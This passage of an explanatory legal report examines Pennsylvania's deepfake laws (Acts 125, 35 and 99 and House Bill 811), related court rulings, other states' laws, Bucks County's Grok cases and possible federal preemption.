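In June 2025, the House had unanimously passed a bill to fill this gap. Its sponsors were Tarik Khan, a Philadelphia Democrat, and Jeremy Shaffer, an Allegheny County Republican. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 811* (2025) would make candidates, parties, political committees, companies and people working for them liable if they knowingly ran a campaign ad containing an undisclosed deepfake within 90 days of an election.

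The disclosure rules would require a video to carry readable text throughout, plus a spoken notice at the beginning and end, stating that it contains deepfake content showing speech or conduct that did not occur. The file would also need embedded, tamper-evident data on who made and edited it. The depicted candidate could sue for punitive damages and legal fees, and a judge could order the ad's removal while the case was pending. Courts could add civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day in municipal races, $50,000 in state races and $250,000 in federal ones, and double those amounts for committees that make only independent expenditures.

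The Garrity ad would probably have violated these rules unless it carried more notices than the line in its script. Shapiro could have sued, and the campaign could have faced penalties of up to $50,000 a day.

The bill went to the Senate committee that Pennycuick chairs. It was still there in March 2026, and she would not commit to a vote, according to *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026). No later action has surfaced, and without a Senate vote the bill expired with the session.

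Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's House passed a bill to bar AI deepfakes in election campaigns* (2025), Representative Paul Takac, a Democrat, objected that deception can start before the 90-day window and continue after election night. He also wanted the bill to cover people with no link to a campaign. In the same article, Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, suggested that other states' laws had helped deter vicious deepfake ads. The 2026 campaign weakened that argument. Solender cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, of $137 million spent on 220 AI-generated ads through October 11, although 31 states by then banned or required disclosure of some political deepfakes.

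#### Free speech objections and court rulings

The 2021 bill that had drawn free speech objections was probably the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1942* (2021), which prohibited deepfakes intended to "harass, annoy or alarm" a candidate or to "unduly influence" a voter. It exempted satire and labeled material, but its intent standard was vague. Most attack ads are meant to annoy a candidate and influence voters, and the bill did not explain when influence becomes undue.

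Sponsors of a later version argued that the First Amendment does not protect fraud and that a 90-day window kept the restriction narrow, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Merski bill would ban misuse of artificial intelligence in campaigns*. The fraud argument is weaker than it sounds because fraud usually means deceiving people to obtain money or something else of value, which a misleading ad need not do. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and declined to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

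California's 2024 law on election deepfakes shows the risk. It restricted deceptive digital content about candidates near an election and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge's concerns included the required label, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

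An appeals court left Minnesota's ban in place after an early challenge by Kohls and a state legislator, because Kohls lacked standing and the legislator had delayed suing. The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

None of these rulings binds Pennsylvania's courts. House Bill 811 avoids some of California's problems because it exempts online platforms and would not cover a private individual acting alone, as Kohls apparently was. It is weaker on satire, because its parody exemption covers only human impersonators. A campaign's AI-generated parody would need the full set of labels if it was realistic enough to count as a deepfake. Act 35 is easier to defend because it requires an intent to defraud or injure, but that requirement also excludes most political deepfakes.

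### Whether the law was needed

Pennsylvania could already prosecute a person who cloned a grandchild's voice to get money. Theft by deception, a much older offense, covers anyone who gets property by creating a false impression, and it is at least a third-degree felony when the amount exceeds $2,000. New York prosecutors also used an older offense against AI fakes when they charged a former City Council candidate with forgery over AI-generated endorsements and news articles, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026).

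Senator Tracy Pennycuick argued that the forgery statute should address deepfakes explicitly, according to her office's *Pennycuick Deepfake Bill Secures Key Committee Passage*. An explicit offense gives police and prosecutors a clear charge for the fake itself, and it makes the felony available even when a scammer seeks a small sum. The gain is modest for large thefts. It is greater in cases like the fabricated recording of the supervisor, where nobody takes money and the victim might otherwise have to rely on a harassment charge or a civil suit for defamation. Shapiro argued for the law mostly by pointing to scams, the cases in which prosecutors needed it least.

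Another objection is that many scammers work from abroad or hide behind false numbers, so a new state crime will not reach them. Pennycuick predicted "a powerful deterrent," but a penalty deters few people who do not expect to be caught. The best reply is that some of them can be found. In November 2026, *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme* (Miller, 2026) reported the indictment of three people over an alleged global fraud that used deepfakes and cloned voices to impersonate executives and lawyers. That case does not appear to involve Pennsylvania's law, and few state or county offices could pursue a fraud on that scale. Act 35 also does little about the local helpers who are easiest to catch. A courier who collects the cash has not made a forged likeness, so prosecutors would need to prove conspiracy or complicity, or charge theft.

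No charge under section 4101.1 had surfaced by early December 2026, 15 months after the law took effect. County prosecutors do not announce every case, so some charges may have drawn no coverage.

A 2026 Pennsylvania case involves conduct similar to what the digital forgery law covers. Federal prosecutors allege that a Montgomery County man posted AI-altered images of a former Whitpain Township police officer and a township official in Ku Klux Klan robes. He also allegedly emailed false claims about the officer to more than 50 people at the officer's new workplace, according to Police1's *Man accused of posting AI image of Pa. officer, town official*. MyChesCo's *Man Charged in Disturbing Cyberstalking Campaign* reported that he faces two federal counts of cyberstalking and was in custody awaiting trial in September. Cyberstalking law let prosecutors charge the alleged harassment as a whole,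 without proving that the images would deceive a reasonable person.

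## How Pennsylvania's laws compare with other state and federal rules

Nearly every state now has some law on deepfakes, and federal law partly overlaps with these state laws. Pennsylvania's two acts prohibit much the same conduct as the other state and federal laws. They differ more in the intent a prosecutor must prove and in how little they require of technology companies.

### State counts and the claim to be first

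Published totals vary because trackers count different kinds of law. The broadest count comes from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that follows state legislation, and is not limited to criminal laws. According to Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, 48 states had enacted laws on sexual deepfakes between 2019 and July 2026. Of these, 36 had addressed both CSAM and intimate images of adults, and 12 had addressed only one, so between 36 and 48 states had a law on each.

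Counts based on narrower criteria are lower. At least 30 states had expressly extended their CSAM statutes to AI-generated material by July 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*. As of January 2026, 28 states banned creating such material, according to figures from the government relations firm MultiState cited in Davis's *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (2026). MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) gives the number of states with criminal laws on explicit deepfakes of adults only as "over half."

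No reliable count was found of how many states have laws against fraudulent deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) puts fraud in one category with consumer protection and extortion, and gives no state total for that category.

Other states outlawed AI-generated CSAM before Pennsylvania did, although in December 2024 NBC Philadelphia's *New Pa. bill cracks down on pornographic, AI-generated deepfakes of children* mistakenly called Pennsylvania the first to approve a bill against it. Missouri and Wyoming criminalized computer-generated CSAM in 2006 and 2007, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Those statutes predate generative AI, but several newer ones also came before Act 125. Louisiana and Texas passed laws protecting minors from explicit deepfakes in 2023, and South Dakota added computer-generated content to its CSAM law in early 2024, according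 to MultiState. The table of state laws in WashU Law's *Explicit Images* includes more than a dozen states whose changes to CSAM law took effect before Pennsylvania's.

States also differ on how real an image must look and whether it must show a real child. Alabama and Arkansas require a depiction "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, while California requires only that it appear to show someone under 18. Arizona's law applies only to images of an actual minor, which largely avoids the First Amendment problem that Act 125 faces. Texas and Washington, like Pennsylvania, took the legally riskier approach of not requiring an actual minor. Washington's law, which took effect on June 11, 2026, covers fabricated sexual images of minors even when no real child exists, according to CHILD USA's *SOL Tracker Update*.

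### Five laws side by side

New Jersey and Washington enacted general deepfake crimes in 2025. New York put its provisions in its fiscal year 2026 budget, which legislators passed in May 2025. The details below come from WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime* for New Jersey, Crowell & Moring for Washington and Newsday for New York.

| Law | Conduct covered | Intent required | Maximum penalty | Developers and platforms | Civil remedy for victims |
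|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Act 125 | Sharing, possessing or viewing realistic fake CSAM; sharing fake nudes of anyone | Knowledge for CSAM; intent to harass, annoy or alarm for fake nudes | 10 years for CSAM; 2 years for a fake nude of an adult | Developers exempt if they promptly report CSAM | None in the act |
| Pennsylvania, Act 35 | Making and distributing a forged digital likeness as genuine | Intent to defraud or injure | 5 years; 7 for a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal | Exempt | None in the act |
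| New Jersey | Making or sharing deceptive deepfakes | Apparently an unlawful purpose, such as furthering another crime | 5 years | No known duty | Victims can sue |
| Washington, House Bill 1205 | Using a forged digital likeness | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | 364 days and $5,000, or more if fraud or identity theft is involved | Platforms exempt if they respond promptly to takedown requests | None known |
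| New York | Making, possessing or promoting AI-generated or altered sexual material of children under 17 | No purpose to harm | Felony | Separate duties for companion bots, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | None known |

Washington's law uses the same term as Act 35, "forged digital likeness," but covers more motives. A person who circulates a fake recording only to frighten someone could violate Washington's law, whereas a Pennsylvania prosecutor would have to argue that fright is an injury. Washington also exempts platforms only if they respond to takedown requests, while Act 35 exempts them either way.

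New Jersey's right to sue matters most when prosecutors decline to act or the person responsible is a minor facing a light penalty. The law grew partly out of the experience of a high school student who learned that whoever made a deepfake of her would receive only a short suspension. Neither of Pennsylvania's acts gives victims a new right to sue, though they may have claims under other law, such as defamation.

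New York went furthest toward regulating companies. Since November 2025, it has required operators of companion bots to detect expressions of self-harm, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a human. Shapiro asked Pennsylvania's legislature for similar rules three months later.

### Users, toolmakers and the Grok cases

Both Pennsylvania acts punish users of AI tools but largely spare the tools' makers. Two legal actions in Bucks County in June 2026 showed the practical effect of this approach. Both cases involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

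Police arrested a 66-year-old New Britain Borough man on felony charges that include sexual abuse of children. The investigation began after X sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children automated reports of 37 images he had allegedly uploaded or shared through Grok in April. Police then searched his home and found that his Grok application contained computer-generated files depicting minors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County man accused of creating child porn using X’s AI chatbot* (2026). These are allegations, and no conviction has been reported.

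Act 125 exempts AI developers who report such material, so the reports that led police to the user would probably help protect the company from prosecution under the same act, even if its software had made the images.

District Attorney Joe Khan used a different kind of law against the company. A day before the arrest became public, he announced that Bucks County had added X, Roblox, Discord and a Meta subsidiary to a federal lawsuit it filed in California in 2023 against other social media companies. In the amended complaint, the county accuses X of ineffective reporting systems and inadequate child safety measures, and alleges that Grok produced sexual images of real people, including young children, on request. The county wants the companies to stop practices it calls deceptive and to repay what it has spent on policing and social services, according to NewtownPANow's *County, District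 Attorney Expands Youth Safety Lawsuit Against Major Tech Firms* (2026).

The civil suit can address a product's design, which neither Pennsylvania act does. But the county must connect that design to its own costs, and X is likely to invoke the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The county's best answer is that Grok generates images itself, so its output is partly the company's own product. FOX 29 Philadelphia's *Bucks County adds X, Roblox, Discord to federal lawsuit against tech companies* (2026) gave no timetable for a decision.

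AI tools can produce sexualized images far faster than prosecutors can charge the people who use them, which is a reason to act against toolmakers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. X restricted the feature in January, but a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found the restrictions easy to bypass, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

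Attorney General Dave Sunday joined 34 other attorneys general that month in a letter pressing xAI for stronger safeguards. The letter, which carries no penalty, asked the company to remove existing images, suspend users who had made them and ensure that its new restrictions did more than put the feature behind a paywall. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, accusing them of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation under its consumer protection law (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). No similar suit by Pennsylvania's attorney general has surfaced.

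xAI has put the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, its first such case, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. That is close to the division of responsibility in Pennsylvania's acts.

A few states have criminal laws aimed at the tools that generate CSAM. Texas made it a felony to use a child's image to train an AI system with the intent to produce CSAM, and Wyoming criminalized developing AI systems designed specifically to produce it. Those laws would cover purpose-built tools but probably not a general chatbot that users misuse.

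### Labels on misleading advertisements

Pennsylvania legislators passed the advertising bill in October 2026, and Shapiro signed it on October 22 as Act 99, the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act. It takes effect on December 21. Unlike the two deepfake acts, it is a civil law that sets disclosure requirements for businesses.

The act applies to advertisers who knowingly, recklessly or willfully use AI-generated or significantly AI-modified content that creates a false impression of the "nature, origin or authenticity" of goods or services. Their ads must disclose this content. The notice must be in the same medium as the content, appear when consumers first encounter that content, and be hard to remove where technically feasible. The act exempts text-only content, parody, satire, commentary and anything evidently fictional. The attorney general or a district attorney can seek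 a court order and a civil fine of up to $3,000, plus legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*.

Shapiro described a much broader law than the text sets out. According to WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026), he wrote on Facebook that "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology" would have to disclose it. Under the text, a furniture store could use an AI-generated background without a label if the picture gave no false impression of the furniture.

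A harder case is a restaurant that advertises a dish it serves with an AI-generated picture. If the picture is accurate, the only false impression may be that it is a photograph. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) notes that the act does not settle whether this is enough to require a label. If the picture makes the dish look much better than it is, the ad may already violate older laws against false advertising. A label under Act 99 does not protect an advertiser from false advertising or other claims, whereas notice is a defense to digital forgery.

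Act 99 makes the advertiser responsible, so it also does not regulate the makers of image generators. WHYY reported that it was still unclear who must comply. For example, a restaurant, its advertising agency and an influencer it pays might all help make one ad.

### Federal crimes and the duty to remove images

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, fills some of the gaps in Act 125. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo for a legislative committee, counts seven offenses in the act. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or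 reputational. The requirements are looser for images of minors, and the maximum penalties are higher.

Unlike Act 125, the federal law could apply to someone who shares a fake nude of a coworker purely to amuse friends, if the coworker suffers harm. It also covers strangers who post real intimate images. But it punishes only publication and threats, so, like Act 125, it doesn't cover fakes of adults that are kept private.

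Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Neither Pennsylvania act gives victims a way to have images taken down. The federal requirement applies only after someone has posted an image and the victim has found it, and it does not cover wholly synthetic images because they show no identifiable person.

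Older federal law is more useful against CSAM. Its definition includes images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. According to the North Dakota Legislature memo, which cites decisions by three federal appeals courts, courts have consistently read federal law to cover such morphed images. Those rulings do not bind Pennsylvania's courts, but they strengthen the state's case for applying Act 125 to morphed images.

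The Bucks County case, in which a 67-year-old Doylestown man pleaded guilty over fakes with four real children's faces, fits that pattern. Thrasher reported the plea on December 4, 2026. There is no confirmed link between his case and the Grok charge.

For wholly synthetic images, federal prosecutors rely on the obscenity statute at issue in *Anderegg*. In January 2026, a federal judge in Florida followed the *Anderegg* trial court's reasoning but reached a different result in *United States v. Yener*. Police had found the defendant's images on his phone at a diner and in a storage unit, and the judge held that the constitutional protection for private possession applies only in the home. If Pennsylvania courts took the same view, a possession charge under Act 125 could depend on where police found the images.

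Among other measures, the ENFORCE Act would add sex offender registration and mandatory supervision after prison to the consequences of that federal offense. The Senate passed the bill in December 2025, but the House had not voted on it as of August 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

### Whether federal law could displace the Pennsylvania acts

The Take It Down Act leaves state laws on intimate images in place, according to WashU Law. The larger threat to state rules is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, six days before Shapiro signed Act 35.

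Trump revived the effort with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed a review of state AI laws and called for a federal framework that would override conflicting ones, with an exception for child safety. The order could not repeal Pennsylvania's acts by itself, because Congress would have to pass any general override of state law.

The White House's *National Policy Framework*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. It would specifically protect state bans on CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM. It would bar states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for things that are lawful without it, and from punishing developers for other people's crimes.

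If Congress enacted those principles as written, the effects on Pennsylvania would probably be uneven:

- **Act 125's CSAM provisions** would survive, because the framework names this kind of law. Preemption would not affect the separate First Amendment problem.
- **Act 125's rules on fake nudes of adults** are less secure. Because section 3131 covers strangers who post fake nudes but not those who post real ones, a defendant could argue that the state is punishing the use of AI for something otherwise lawful. The state could answer that the section also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software, and that the conduct may be harassment in any case.
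- **Act 35** would be fairly safe. It is mainly a fraud law, it never mentions AI and it already exempts developers. The misdemeanor for fakes meant only to injure fits the fraud exception less neatly.
- **Act 99** is the most exposed, because it requires a label only when an advertiser uses AI. Its defense would be that it applies only to misleading ads and therefore protects consumers.

The framework could matter more to lawsuits like Bucks County's. A company could argue that holding it liable for Grok images punishes a developer for its users' crimes. The county could reply that it is suing over the company's own design choices and its assurances to parents. States with laws on how AI systems are trained or built, such as Texas and Wyoming, would also have a harder time defending their laws than Pennsylvania would.

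No federal statute was known to have adopted the framework by early December 2026. Pennsylvania's acts therefore remain enforceable alongside federal law, and prosecutors can bring state or federal charges when conduct violates both.
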